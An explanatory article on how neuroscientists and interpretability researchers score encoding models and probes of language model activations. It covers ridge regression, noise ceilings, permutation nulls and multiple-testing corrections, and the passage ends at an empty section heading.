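# Noise ceilings and nuisance baselines as tests of what probes show about language models

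## Encoding models, probes and what a good fit can show

A language model is a neural network that processes text in stages called layers. At each layer, it computes a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, for every token (a word or part of a word). These vectors, called activations, mean little to a human reader until someone relates them to something else.

Neuroscientists and interpretability researchers use nearly the same statistics to make predictions from a language model's activations. Neuroscientists fit a regression, called an encoding model, that uses the model's activations for a text to predict a person's brain activity for the same text. Interpretability researchers, who study how networks work on the inside, train a small model called a probe to predict a label, such as "noun" or "true", from the activations. Both methods produce a score for how accurate the predictions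 are. People have drawn large conclusions from these scores, such as that the brain may be built to predict the next word or that a language model has a concept of truth. Both fields argue about whether the scores support such conclusions.

### Predicting a voxel from a text

Functional MRI (fMRI) tracks blood oxygen, an indirect sign of neural activity, in small cubes of brain tissue called voxels. In *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*, Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024) reanalysed a widely used fMRI dataset. In one of the dataset's experiments, nine people read 96 four-sentence passages, and the scanner took one image after every sentence. The resulting table has 384 rows, one per sentence, and 92,450 columns, one per voxel.

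To predict a column, Feghhi and colleagues fed each sentence to the language model GPT2-XL along with the earlier sentences of its passage. They picked one of the model's 48 layers and added up the activations of the sentence's tokens, which turned each sentence into a vector x of 1,600 numbers. The encoding model predicts a voxel's response y as a weighted sum of those numbers:

ŷ = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₆₀₀x₁₆₀₀

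Each voxel gets its own weights. The inputs can come from a language model, but they can also be word categories or the amount of motion in a video. *The Voxelwise Encoding Model framework*, a tutorial on the method, treats each set of features as a hypothesis about what a part of the brain represents.

There is an obvious problem with 1,600 weights and 384 sentences. Ordinary least squares, which picks the weights with the smallest squared error, can match the training responses exactly, noise included. Ridge regression is the usual remedy. It minimises

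Σᵢ (yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² + λ(w₁² + w₂² + …)

where λ, the penalty, sets how much large weights cost. Researchers normally choose λ by trying several values on data they have set aside for the purpose.

The penalty doesn't shrink everything equally. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, write the solution out for each principal component, that is, for each of a set of uncorrelated directions in the activations. With n training examples, the weight on a direction is

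w = (covariance with the target) / (variance along the direction + λ/n)

When λ is zero, a direction along which the activations hardly vary has a very small divisor, so a small chance covariance with the target produces a very large weight. Ridge keeps the divisor from falling below λ/n and barely changes the weights along directions with high variance.

### Predicting a label from a network

A probe can use the same regression with a different target. Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, probed 25 language models, from BERT Base with 110 million parameters to Llama 3.1 with 8 billion. One of their questions was whether the activations carry a word's inflection, such as the past tense of "walked". They ran whole sentences through each model and recorded the activation at the target word in every layer, using the last token where the model had split the word into several.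 Each possible label became a column of ones and zeros, and a ridge regression predicted all the columns at once:

W = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹ XᵀY

Here X holds the activations, with one row per word, Y holds the labels, and I is the identity matrix. The predicted label is in effect the one whose column has the highest prediction. For English, accuracy stayed near 0.9 to 1.0 in all layers.

So inflection is decodable from these models at every depth, but what is decodable depends on the kind of probe. A linear probe can only take weighted sums. If researchers put no limit on the probe's complexity, they learn very little about a particular layer from its success, because each layer computes its activations from the one before. If a probe can recover something from a late layer, a strong enough probe could also recover it from an earlier layer or from the raw input. Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky (2021),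 in *Probing artificial neural networks*, note that neuroscientists call this "decoding from the retina". A powerful enough decoder can recognise objects from retinal signals, but nobody concludes that the retina recognises objects. Restricting the probe carries the opposite risk, that of missing information that is present. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) points out that when a linear probe fails, the information may still be there in a form that no weighted sum can recover.

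### Held-out data and the two usual scores

A model with thousands of weights will fit its training data well almost regardless of whether there is anything to find. Researchers therefore score it on held-out data, examples not used in the fitting. Emneby and colleagues probed Llama-2-7B for the birth years of named people, using 8,000 names and 4,096 numbers per activation. They scaled the years so that always guessing the average would give a squared error of about 1, and trained their probes on four fifths of the names. An ordinary least squares probe had an error of 0.05 on those names and 0.38 on the rest. A ridge probe had a much higher training error, 0.27, but predicted the held-out years better, with an error of 0.28.

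What a test score shows depends on which data the researcher holds out. Kriegeskorte and Douglas (2019), in *Interpreting encoding and decoding models*, describe a linear classifier that tells from brain activity whether a person saw a cat or a dog. If the test uses new recordings for the same two pictures, success shows only that the two pictures produce different activity, which would be true even in the retina. To claim that a brain region separates cats from dogs, the researcher has to test on cats and dogs that weren't in the training data. Using more pictures doesn't help if the same ones appear in training and test, since the classifier has enough weights to overfit to a larger set too.

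For continuous targets such as voxel responses, Oota, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks and Brain Alignment*, list Pearson correlation and R² among the common scores. Correlation, r, measures how closely predictions and responses rise and fall together, on a scale from −1 to 1. Feghhi and colleagues use the out-of-sample R²:

R² = 1 − (model's mean squared error) / (mean squared error of predicting the training mean)

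Both errors come from the held-out data. A score of 1 means the predictions were perfect, 0 means they were no better than predicting the average of the training responses, and a negative score means they were worse.

Correlation and out-of-sample R² can disagree. If the held-out responses are 1, 2 and 3, the training mean is 2, and the model predicts 11, 12 and 13, the correlation is 1 but the R² is −149. Correlation ignores errors of scale and offset. It also makes weak fits look stronger than they are, since predictions that correlate with the responses at 0.3 account for at most 9% of the variance, even after the best possible rescaling. Feghhi and colleagues prefer R² because it can be read as a share of variance, which makes it possible to work out how much one set of features explains beyond another. For the measure they draw on *The out-of-sample R²* (2023), which also provides tests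 for whether a score exceeds zero and whether two models' scores differ.

Before averaging R² over thousands of voxels, Feghhi and colleagues set negative values to zero so that a few very noisy voxels cannot pull the average down. As a result, the average can be slightly above zero by chance alone.

### Which way the regression runs

Both the GPT2-XL and inflection examples use a language model's activations as the input to the regression, but the researchers want to learn about different systems. In the fMRI study, they want to learn about the brain, and the regression predicts its responses. In the inflection study, they want to learn about the network, and the regression predicts a label from its activations. Neuroscientists call a regression from features to the system under study an encoder and one from the system to features a decoder, so a probe, in the usual sense, is a decoder.

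According to Ivanova and colleagues, a decoder shows whether a feature can be predicted from the activity, without accounting for other sources of variance in that activity. An encoder shows how much of the system's variance the feature explains. Two features can be equally decodable while one explains much more of the variance, and Ivanova and colleagues think that one is probably closer to what the system represents.

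A linear probe can decode a feature perfectly even when that feature explains an arbitrarily small share of the variance in the activations. Suppose a layer's activations have 100 uncorrelated coordinates, each with a variance of 1. One coordinate is +1 when the word is a noun and −1 when it isn't, and half the words are nouns. The other 99 vary independently of whether the word is a noun. A linear probe can use the noun coordinate alone to classify every word correctly. An encoding model that predicts the 100 coordinates from the noun label reproduces one coordinate exactly and can do no better than the mean on the other 99, so it explains 1% of the variance. If those 99 coordinates were multiplied by ten, the share would drop to about 0.01%, but the probe would still classify every word correctly.

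Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, prove the general version. If the activations are a linear function of the feature plus a remainder uncorrelated with it, the reverse R² is

(variance due to the feature) / (variance due to the feature + variance of the remainder)

A high probe score does not limit how much of the activations the probed property leaves unexplained. They also tested prediction in both directions in DINOv3, a vision model, using drawn scenes in which they knew the position of every person and animal. They could predict the positions from the activations with an R² of 0.88, but the activations from the positions with an R² of only 0.18.

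Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Decodability*, found something similar in wav2vec2, a speech model. At the best layer for each, a probe identified the speaker with 94.5% accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3%, adjusted for unequal class sizes. But when the researchers predicted the activations from a set of features, leaving out the phonetic features hurt the fit more than leaving out the speaker, so the higher probe accuracy does not show that speaker identity matters more to the model. In a version of the model tuned to recognise speakers, a probe could still decode speech sounds from the top layers, although phonetic features explained almost none of the variance there.

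An encoder's result depends on how richly the researcher describes each feature, so it isn't necessarily truer than a decoder's. When Shen and colleagues cut their description of word meaning from 100 numbers to 25, its measured contribution to the wav2vec2 activations fell to about 57% of its earlier value. A feature that accounts for little variance can still affect the model's output. Emneby and colleagues swapped two people's values along one direction in Llama-2-7B, and the model's predicted birth decade moved towards the other person's. The variance along that direction was 3.83, compared with 25,570 along the largest component at the same layer, and the two overlapped little.

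Kriegeskorte and Douglas regard the direction of the regression as a technical matter if the aim is only to show that a brain region contains some information, but they think it matters when testing a theory of what the brain computes. An encoder of sensory responses can serve as a model of the process because it runs in the causal direction, from stimulus to brain, whereas a decoder that recovers the stimulus runs backwards. They also warn against reading too much into a successful encoder, since many different sets of features can produce identical predictions and a good fit doesn't single out the researcher's set. This problem is severe for encoding models built on language models, because the activations mix so many aspects of language. *A Low-Rank Space Captures Linear Alignment Between LLM and Human Neural Activity* (2026) states that a good fit establishes that the relevant information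 is linearly accessible, but not which components carry it.

### What a raw score leaves open

Noise in brain recordings limits how well even a perfect encoding model can score. Neuroscientists call this limit the noise ceiling and estimate it from how well repeated recordings agree. An R² of 0.10 on a voxel is close to the best possible score if the ceiling is 0.12, but if the ceiling is 0.60, the model has yet to explain most of what it could.

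It also depends on whether other features would have scored as well. If sentence length alone gets 0.10 on the same voxel, the result gives no reason to attribute the language model's score to its grasp of meaning. A nuisance baseline is the score from features like length, which predict the target but have no theoretical interest. Kriegeskorte and Douglas want researchers to report what share of the explainable variance an encoding model captures and to compare it with other models, because even a bad model can explain significant variance, particularly if it has many fitted weights. They call treating one significant result as support for one model the single-model-significance fallacy.

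The same two questions apply to a probe. Shen and colleagues imagine one that recovers grammatical category with 85% accuracy. Many words almost always belong to one category, so the probe may be detecting which word it is and getting the category from that. A probe given only the word's identity might then do just as well. As for the upper limit, it is hard to say what accounts for the missing 15%. The network may lack the information, the probe may be too simple to extract it, or some labels may be wrong.

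Neuroscientists' answers don't transfer directly to probes. In an encoding study, the noise is in the brain responses that the regression predicts, and researchers can measure it by repeating the recording. A probe predicts labels supplied by the researcher from activations that can be read exactly. The probe also does some learning of its own on the representations it is supposed to test, so some researchers give it a control task with arbitrary labels to see how much it can learn by itself. Can researchers give a probe's score both a defensible upper limit and a baseline that rules out uninteresting explanations, so that they can test "the model represents this concept" the same way as a claim about the brain?

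## How noise ceilings are estimated in brain recordings

If someone hears the same story twice in a scanner, a voxel will not respond in exactly the same way both times. An encoding model predicts the response from the story alone, so it makes the same prediction for both hearings and must be wrong about at least one of them. The more the responses vary between hearings, the larger this unavoidable error is.

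### The ceiling on a correlation

Suppose a researcher presents a series of sentences n times each. The simplest model of a voxel's response on one trial is

y = s + e

The signal s is the same every time a given sentence appears. The noise e varies from trial to trial, has mean zero and is independent of the sentence. Researchers usually average the n responses to each sentence, which leaves the signal unchanged and divides the noise variance by n. If the signal has variance σₛ² across sentences and the noise has variance σₑ², the averaged response ȳ has variance σₛ² + σₑ²/n.

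Now take any model f that predicts responses from the sentences. Apart from chance, its predictions can't covary with the noise, so they correlate with the averaged response only through the signal:

corr(f, ȳ) = corr(f, s) × √(σₛ² / (σₛ² + σₑ²/n))

The factor corr(f, s) is at most 1, and it equals 1 when the model predicts the signal perfectly, up to scale and offset. The square root, which doesn't depend on the model, is the noise ceiling. *Estimating noise ceilings for the Pearson correlation coefficient* (2026), a tutorial, proves that the bound holds for every model, linear or not. Researchers divide a model's score by the ceiling because this leaves corr(f, s), the correlation the model would have had with noise-free responses.

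If a voxel has a signal variance of 1 and a noise variance of 4, its response averaged over ten trials has a variance of 1 + 4/10 = 1.4, and the ceiling is √(1/1.4) = 0.845. With three trials the ceiling would be 0.65, and with a hundred it would be 0.98. The ceiling therefore depends on the number of trials as well as on the brain, so two laboratories that recorded this voxel over three and ten trials couldn't compare their raw correlations.

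If the score is an R² rather than a correlation, the ceiling is the square of 0.845, which is 1/1.4 = 0.714. This is the share of the averaged response's variance that comes from the signal. It is also the expected correlation between two separate sets of ten-trial averages, which is why psychologists call it the reliability.

### Estimating it from repeated trials

Nobody can observe the signal directly, so researchers estimate its variance from the trials. One way is to split the ten trials at random into two halves of five, average the responses to each sentence within each half, and correlate the two sets of averages across sentences. In the example, each five-trial average has a variance of 1 + 4/5 = 1.8. The two averages have only the signal in common, so the expected correlation is 1/1.8 = 0.556.

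That is the reliability of five-trial averages, however, and the encoding model has to predict ten-trial averages, which contain half as much noise variance. The Spearman-Brown formula corrects for this:

reliability of all trials = 2r / (1 + r)

Here r is the split-half correlation. A correlation of 0.556 implies that the noise variance in a five-trial average is 0.8 times the signal variance. Doubling the trials halves this ratio to 0.4, and 1/(1 + 0.4) is 0.714, the same value the formula gives. The ceiling is the square root of 0.714, or 0.845. Charles Spearman and William Brown published the formula in 1910 for mental tests, with test items in place of trials and people in place of stimuli. Researchers could also apply it to several people's labels for the same sentences.

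Each random split gives a slightly different estimate, so researchers average over many splits. *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores* (Maier, Gruaz and colleagues, 2026) recommends averaging after the Spearman-Brown correction but before taking the square root. The tutorial takes each split's square root before averaging, and warns that the estimate is unreliable when split-half correlations are near zero or negative.

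With 20 trials there are already 92,378 ways to split them. Schoppe, Harper and colleagues (2016), in *Measuring the Performance of Neural Models*, showed that researchers can skip the splitting. They compare the variance of the averaged response with the mean variance of single trials. If the trials were identical, averaging would not change the variance, and if they were pure noise, averaging would divide it by n. Solving for the signal gives

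σₛ² = (n × variance of the average − mean variance of single trials) / (n − 1)

In the example this is (10 × 1.4 − 5)/9 = 1. The remaining 4 units of single-trial variance are noise, and the ceiling is again 0.845. Maier and colleagues call this the across-trial variance method. Their formula uses how much the trials differ at each time point, which is equivalent if the researcher first subtracts each trial's mean. *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, a 2026 study, applies the method to neurons recorded over ten repetitions.

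Schoppe and colleagues also considered which measure of model performance to normalise by the estimated signal. An older measure, which Sahani and Linden introduced in 2002, subtracts the variance of the model's errors from the variance of the response and divides the result by the signal variance. The score can be far below zero. A model that always predicts the same firing rate gets zero, whatever the rate, and one that outputs random numbers gets a negative score. In recordings from ferrets' auditory cortex, some neurons had clearly negative scores even though the squared normalised correlation indicated that the model had captured 20 to 30% of their explainable variance. The mean score for one set of 77 neurons was 15%, and setting negative values to zero would have raised it to over 19%.

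Schoppe and colleagues prefer the normalised correlation because errors in a prediction's scale or offset are easy to correct, whereas a failure to track how the response rises and falls is not. This is a good argument when scoring a single model, but a weaker one when comparing sets of features, which is what Feghhi and colleagues chose R² for.

### The missing square root

Split-half reliability is the ceiling on a model's R², even though it is calculated from a correlation. The ceiling on the model's correlation is the square root of the reliability. Van Bree, Styrnal and Hebart (2025), in *How Much Variance Does Your Model Explain?*, point out that researchers who leave out the square root get a ceiling that is too low, which makes the model seem closer to it than it is.

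If a model's predictions correlate at 0.6 with the averaged responses of the voxel above, dividing by the ceiling gives 0.6/0.845 = 0.71. Mistakenly dividing by the reliability gives 0.6/0.714 = 0.84. Omitting the Spearman-Brown correction as well gives 0.6/0.556 = 1.08, which is above the perfect score of 1.

The mistake matters most where data are poor. It inflates the normalised score by about 5% when reliability is 0.9, but more than triples it when reliability is 0.1. According to van Bree and colleagues, an analysis of the literature suggests that the mistaken reading is the most common one, so a published percentage of the noise ceiling may be hard to interpret without checking which formula was used.

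Even when the ceiling is right, a normalised correlation has to be squared to give the share of explainable variance that the model explains. A normalised correlation of 0.71 therefore corresponds to about 50% of that variance, not 71%. In this example, the model's R² can be at most 0.36 and the ceiling on R² is 0.714, which gives a ratio of 0.50.

### When the repeats come from different people

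Stories and films are long, so many experiments play them only once to each participant. Researchers then treat the participants as the repeated trials. In sensory areas, where people respond much alike, researchers often average across participants and use the methods above. Averaging works less well in language areas. People differ in anatomy and in where each function is located in the brain, so averaging the voxels at one location can cancel real signals. Researchers instead fit an encoding model to each person separately and test it on that person's unaveraged responses.

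The ceiling for an unaveraged response is √(σₛ²/(σₛ² + σₑ²)), which does not depend on the number of trials. For the example voxel, it is √(1/5) = 0.447. Researchers commonly estimate this ceiling in three ways.

The leave-one-out correlation compares one person's response with the average of everyone else's. If all ten people in the example had the same signal, it would be 0.372. This is below 0.447 because the average of the other nine responses still contains some noise.

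The trial-to-mean correlation does the same but leaves the person in the average. Part of that person's noise then appears on both sides of the comparison, which raises the result to 0.529. As the number of people grows, both estimates approach 0.447, so under these ideal conditions the true ceiling lies between them.

Schrimpf, Blank and colleagues (2021), in *The neural architecture of language*, used a more elaborate procedure. They picked one participant as the target and trained a linear regression to predict that person's responses from those of other participants, just as they would from a language model's activations. They scored the predictions on held-out stimuli. Then they varied the number of other participants and extrapolated to infinitely many. Maier and colleagues give the curve behind the extrapolation as

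ceiling from n people = c × (1 − e^(−n/τ))

where the researcher fits c and τ to the scores, and c is the final ceiling. The idea is that an unlimited supply of human brains should predict another human brain as well as anything could. Of the 23 papers whose methods Maier and colleagues list, ten use this procedure, all of them on language.

### What goes wrong when people differ

So far, every trial has contained the same signal. Maier and colleagues replace this assumption with a more general one. They write each recording as an offset, plus a weighted sum of signals that the stimulus evokes, plus noise:

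response = b + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + e

The signals φ are common to all trials, but the weights w may change from trial to trial, and almost certainly do when the trials come from different participants.

As an extreme case, suppose ten people watch a film and their recordings contain no noise. At one location in the brain, five people's voxels follow a signal A and the other five's follow a signal B, where A and B are uncorrelated and equally strong. An encoding model with A and B among its features, fitted to each person separately, could predict everyone's responses perfectly, so the true ceiling is 1. But the leave-one-out correlation is only 0.62, because the average of the other nine people mixes A with B. Adding more people would raise it towards a limit of 0.71. The trial-to-mean correlation is 0.71 even with ten people, so it is no longer an upper bound on the true ceiling.

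The across-trial variance method does better on the same data. It estimates the ceiling for the average of the ten people at 0.94, when the true ceiling is also 1. The estimate is too low because the method counts differences between people as noise. Maier and colleagues show that this error shrinks in proportion to 1/n, and that the split-half method has nearly the same error.

Predicting from other participants would give the right answer here, since the regression can find someone whose voxel follows A and ignore the rest. It is the only one of the three single-trial estimates that can reach the true ceiling when people differ. In practice, though, the regression overfits when the number of time points is limited, because every voxel of every other participant is a predictor and each added person brings more weights to fit. The exponential curve does not account for this overfitting, and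 it also assumes that the scores level off quickly. Both push the extrapolated ceiling down, and Maier and colleagues suggest that this may be why encoding models so often score above ceilings estimated this way.

One error goes in the opposite direction and makes the ceiling too high. The estimated signal variance is a difference between two noisy quantities, and in a voxel with hardly any signal it is often negative. A negative number has no real square root, so researchers set it to zero. They keep the estimates that are too high by chance, so the average is too high. Taking the square root then enlarges the error. If chance makes 4% of the variance look like signal, the ceiling comes out at 0.2. For weak signals in short recordings, this error in the split-half and across-trial variance methods shrinks only with the fourth root of the number of time points, so halving it takes a recording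 sixteen times as long.

Maier and colleagues checked their formulas on simulated recordings, whose true ceiling they knew, and compared the patterns with three real datasets. In two, one person saw the same images repeatedly, 12 times in an fMRI scanner and 80 times with electrodes on the scalp. In the third, 16 people watched an episode of *Sherlock* in a scanner. The simulations matched the formulas closely. When simulated people differed, the trial-to-mean correlation fell below the true ceiling with about eight or more people, and prediction from other participants levelled off far below it.

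| Estimate | Repeated trials in one person | Different people |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Across-trial variance | Correct, apart from the upward error for weak signals | Too low, but less so with more people |
| Split-half with correction | The same, given an even number of equally noisy trials | Too low, but less so with more people |
| Leave-one-out correlation | Too low, but approaches the ceiling | Too low with any number of people |
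| Trial-to-mean correlation | Too high, but approaches the ceiling, unless the trial is much less noisy than the others | Often too low, so not an upper bound |
| Prediction from other participants | Seldom used | Too low in practice |

For averaged responses, they recommend the across-trial variance method in all cases, but only as a lower bound when the trials come from different people. For unaveraged responses from one person, the leave-one-out and trial-to-mean correlations can serve as lower and upper bounds, respectively. For unaveraged responses from different people, only lower bounds are available. The researcher should use the highest one for each voxel, choosing it on separate data to avoid selecting an estimate that is high by chance.

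They also want researchers who have only a lower bound on the ceiling to report a range. If a model correlates at 0.20 with a voxel whose ceiling is at least 0.25, its normalised score lies between 0.20 and 0.80. In the *Sherlock* dataset, the true ceiling for averaged responses could in principle be anywhere between the across-trial variance estimate and 1, because many combinations of noise and individual differences would produce the same estimates.

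These results depend on the noise being independent between trials. If trials share some noise, for example from slow scanner drift within a run, all five estimates are too high. The size of the errors in the language studies is also still unknown, because none of the three real datasets tests language alone.

### A ceiling from ten hearings of one story

*Scaling laws for language encoding models in fMRI* (Antonello, Vaidya and Huth, 2023) used unusually good data for estimating a ceiling. Three people each listened to about 20 hours of podcasts, which provided the training data for the encoding models, and to one test story ten times. The researchers averaged the ten responses to the test story and used the method of Schoppe and colleagues to estimate a ceiling for each voxel.

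They then tested an encoding model built on OPT-30B, a language model with 30 billion parameters. Its raw correlations with one listener's voxels peaked at 0.82. They subtracted the correlations from the ceilings to map how much room for improvement was left. The model was close to the ceiling in the precuneus, a region on the inner surface of the brain, and in higher auditory cortex. It was still well below the ceiling in the angular gyrus, which many researchers associate with high-level meaning, and in parts of the prefrontal cortex.

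In some voxels the normalised score came out above 1. A model's true score can't exceed the true noise ceiling, but both are estimated from a limited recording, and in a noisy voxel the estimated ceiling may by chance be smaller than the estimated score. For example, a correlation of 0.15 divided by an estimated ceiling of 0.10 gives 1.5. Antonello and colleagues therefore raised every ceiling below 0.25 to 0.25, which turns that 1.5 into 0.6, and left off their maps any voxels with ceilings of 0.35 or less. These cut-offs are sensible but arbitrary, and they affect any average over noisy voxels.

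The ceilings could also be somewhat low because someone hearing a story for the tenth time knows how it ends and may not respond as they did the first time. Maier and colleagues note that such changes within one person have the same effect as differences between people, although more repetitions reduce this effect.

### The claim that GPT2-XL explained everything explainable

Schrimpf and colleagues drew a much stronger conclusion from data with much less repetition. They compared 43 language models on three datasets: fMRI of people reading short passages, which Feghhi and colleagues later reanalysed; recordings from electrodes on the surface of the brain while five people read 52 sentences; and fMRI of five people listening to stories. For each model, they took the best layer, computed its typical correlation with held-out responses, and divided that by the dataset's ceiling.

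GPT2-XL scored close to 100% of the ceiling on the passages and sentences, and 32% on the stories. Schrimpf and colleagues wrote that the best models explain nearly 100% of the explainable variance in responses to sentences. They also found that models that predicted the next word better had higher brain scores, and they took the results together as strong evidence that the brain's language system is optimised for prediction.

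The ceilings were low, at 0.32 for the passages, 0.17 for the sentences and 0.20 for the stories. These are limits on a correlation, so by this estimate only about 10% of the variance in the responses was explainable even for the passages. GPT2-XL had captured nearly all of the explainable variance, but that was a small part of the total. For comparison, Schrimpf and colleagues cite a ceiling of 0.82, or 67% of the variance, for recordings from neurons in monkeys' visual cortex. They doubt that language areas will ever be as reliable, because activity there probably depends on more than the stimulus.

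The ceilings may also have been too low. They were extrapolated to infinitely many participants, and two of the datasets had only four other people to extrapolate from. Schrimpf and colleagues called the extrapolated value the most conservative choice, since a higher ceiling lowers the normalised scores. The later analysis by Maier and colleagues, including Schrimpf, implies that it wasn't conservative enough. If the true ceiling for the passages were 0.40, a model's score of 100% would fall to 80%, and the model would explain 64% of the explainable variance.

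Repetition can expose limits in the models as well as in the brain data. Chen and Bonner (2024), in *How to estimate noise ceilings for computational models of visual cortex*, point out that retraining a network from different random starting weights produces different activations. They found that this inconsistency strongly limits how much of the visual cortex's response models can explain. It matters more for claims about what a type of network has in common with the brain than for claims about one trained network.

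Even with a perfect estimate of the ceiling, a score of 100% would not show how the model reached it. These methods count as signal whatever repeats when the stimulus repeats, including changes in heart rate or gaze at the same points of a film. Effects of the scanner can repeat too. Antonello and colleagues found that some voxels drift during the first minute or so of every scan, and that language models with long contexts can predict the drift because the amount of preceding text indicates how recently the story began. They discarded the first 100 seconds of each test story because the effect could inflate scores by up to 20%.

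If a voxel's response simply rose from the first sentence of each passage to the last, a language model could reach the ceiling only because its activations encoded each sentence's position. This was a real possibility for GPT2-XL, since *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains* (2026) reports that position and word rate account for over 98% of the neural variance that an untrained GPT2-XL explains.

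## Shuffled data as a null, and shuffled splits as an error

Besides the noise ceiling, researchers need to know what score they would get if the stimuli were unrelated to the responses, because a regression with many weights will produce some correlation by chance. They measure this score by pairing the responses with the wrong stimuli and rerunning the analysis.

Some researchers have also shuffled their data when dividing it into training and test sets. This puts neighbouring moments of one recording in both sets and can raise a score for reasons unrelated to language.

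### The permutation test

Suppose a person reads 200 unrelated sentences in random order, with pauses long enough for the response to each one to fade. An encoding model predicts a voxel's held-out responses with a correlation of 0.15. To test this score, the researcher reassigns the responses to the sentences at random, fits the model again and scores it as before. Repeating this B times gives a set of scores called the permutation null. The p-value is

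p = (k + 1) / (B + 1)

where k is the number of shuffled scores at least as high as the real one. If B is 99 and three of the shuffled scores are 0.15 or higher, p is 4/100, or 0.04.

The formula comes from ranking the scores. If the sentences are unrelated to the responses, the real pairing is one more random pairing, and its score is equally likely to take any rank among all 100. It therefore has a 4% chance of ranking in the top four.

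Many researchers have used k/B instead, but *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero* (Phipson and Smyth, 2010) shows that this is usually too lenient. With 100 shuffles, k/B is at most 0.05 when k is 0 to 5. Those are 6 of the 101 possible ranks, so the false-positive rate is 5.9% rather than 5%. k/B can also be zero, which would mean that chance could never have produced the score. With the correct formula and 99 shuffles, p can't be lower than 0.01.

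The researcher has to repeat on the shuffled data every step that could have raised the real score by luck. If they report the best of 48 layers for the real data but use a single fixed layer for the shuffled data, the real score has had 48 chances to be high and each shuffled score only one.

*What Makes Linguistic Representations Good Models of High-Level Visual Perception* (2026) retrained its encoding models on 1,000 shuffled versions of the training responses. Refitting thousands of regressions this way is slow. A faster option is to keep the fitted model and shuffle only the held-out responses. This tests whether one set of predictions matches the responses better than chance, but it doesn't test the fitting procedure. Both methods also work for probes, with labels shuffled instead of responses.

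### Why time series need blocks

The ranking argument works only if the data are exchangeable, meaning that under the null hypothesis every rearrangement is as likely as the one observed. In *Multi-level block permutation*, Winkler, Webster and colleagues (2015) point out that some rearrangements do not preserve the original dependence between observations, and that researchers should leave these out of the null.

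Brain recordings made during a continuous story have this kind of dependence. Blood flow takes several seconds to rise and fall, so a voxel's response at one moment resembles its response a moment earlier (temporal autocorrelation). Smooth series often correlate by accident, as when two series drift upwards during a scan for unrelated reasons. Shuffling individual time points turns a smooth series into a jagged one, which rarely correlates with anything. The shuffled scores then cluster too tightly around zero, so an accidental correlation looks significant.

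Zhu and Xie (2026), in *Nonsense nonlinear correlations between independent random walks*, measured this error in an extreme case. They simulated pairs of independent random walks, series in which each value is the previous one plus a random step. At a nominal 5% level, a permutation test that shuffled individual time points falsely detected dependence in 94% of pairs with 100 points and in every pair with 500 or 2,000. When they ran the same test on the independent steps, the rate was about 5%. They also proved that the false-positive rate for random walks approaches 100% as the series get longer. Voxel responses don't wander as freely as random walks, so the error in fMRI should be smaller, but it has the same cause.

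The usual remedy is to shuffle whole blocks. According to *Brain alignment of reasoning and action representations from vision-language and action models* (2026), the standard method for fMRI is to cut the recording into blocks of ten consecutive scans and shuffle the blocks, keeping the order within each.

Suppose a ten-minute story yields 300 scans, and a model's predictions correlate with a voxel at 0.12. If the researcher shuffles individual scans, the null correlations have a standard deviation of about 0.06, and perhaps one of 99 shuffles reaches 0.12, which gives a p-value of 0.02. But if the series are so smooth that the 300 scans are equivalent to only 100 independent ones, the true standard deviation of the null correlations is about 0.10. With a null that preserves the smoothness, about 11 of the 99 correlations would reach 0.12, and the p-value would be 0.12.

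Longer blocks preserve more of the autocorrelation but allow fewer rearrangements. Five blocks have only 120 possible orders, so the p-value cannot be lower than 1/120.

Researchers can break the pairing in other ways, and the choice affects what they are testing. Geirnaert, Bertrand and colleagues (2026) compared four methods in *Modeling and Interpreting Correlations, Null Distributions and Significance Levels in Neural Tracking*, using scalp recordings from 121 people who had listened to a story. They reconstructed features of the speech, such as its changing loudness, from the recordings and correlated each reconstruction with the real feature over five-second windows. Shuffling individual samples gave by far the narrowest null. Shifting the feature in time, with the end wrapping round to the start, preserved its smoothness, but small shifts left it partly aligned with the recording,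 so the null correlations did not average zero.

Geirnaert and colleagues prefer to compare the reconstruction with a real excerpt from another part of the story. The null hypothesis is then that the brain response is no more closely related to the speech the person heard than to other speech of the same kind. They also show why a raw correlation means little without its null. One of the highest correlations among the eight features they tested came from loudness filtered to between 1 and 1.1 cycles per second, which is close to a sine wave and easy to reconstruct but carries almost no information about the speech.

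### Thousands of tests and a dead salmon

An encoding study usually tests every voxel separately, so some voxels will pass by chance even if each test is correct. Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009) demonstrated this in *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon* by scanning a dead salmon with fMRI. They showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it what emotion each person was feeling. They tested 8,064 voxels for a difference between photographs and rest, with a threshold of p < 0.001. Sixteen voxels passed, including a cluster inside the salmon's brain cavity.

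With 8,064 tests at that threshold, chance alone should produce about eight false positives. Sixteen isn't very surprising, since neighbouring voxels share noise and tend to pass together. Bennett and colleagues also did not correct for autocorrelation, which they describe as a separate problem.

Researchers commonly correct for the number of tests in two ways. Some limit the family-wise error rate, which is the probability of even one false positive across all the tests. The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests. For the salmon, a family-wise rate of 5% would require each voxel to reach p < 0.0000062. Others limit the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false positives among the voxels that pass. If 1,000 voxels pass at a rate of 5%, about 50 of them are probably false positives. This correction is less strict, and many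 encoding studies use it. No voxel in the salmon passed either correction, even when Bennett and colleagues relaxed the limit to 25%.

In the longer journal version, Bennett and colleagues found that 193 of the 260 relevant fMRI studies published in *NeuroImage* in 2008 (74%) had made such corrections. People outside neuroscience now refer to the salmon too. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) applies the name to analyses that find explanations in networks with random weights.

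With B shuffles, p can't be lower than 1/(B + 1), so a Bonferroni correction over 8,064 voxels at the 5% level needs at least 161,279 shuffles. We can use far fewer by applying each shuffle to all voxels at once and recording only the highest score. A voxel passes if its real score exceeds 95% of these maxima, which keeps the family-wise error rate at 5%.

Multiple testing also makes the k/B mistake more serious. With 1,000 shuffles and the 92,450 voxels of the reading experiment that Feghhi and colleagues reanalysed, about 92 voxels would get a p-value of exactly zero by chance. Phipson and Smyth note that no correction for multiple testing can remove these zeros, because zero multiplied by any number of tests is still zero.

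### Neighbouring sentences on both sides of the split

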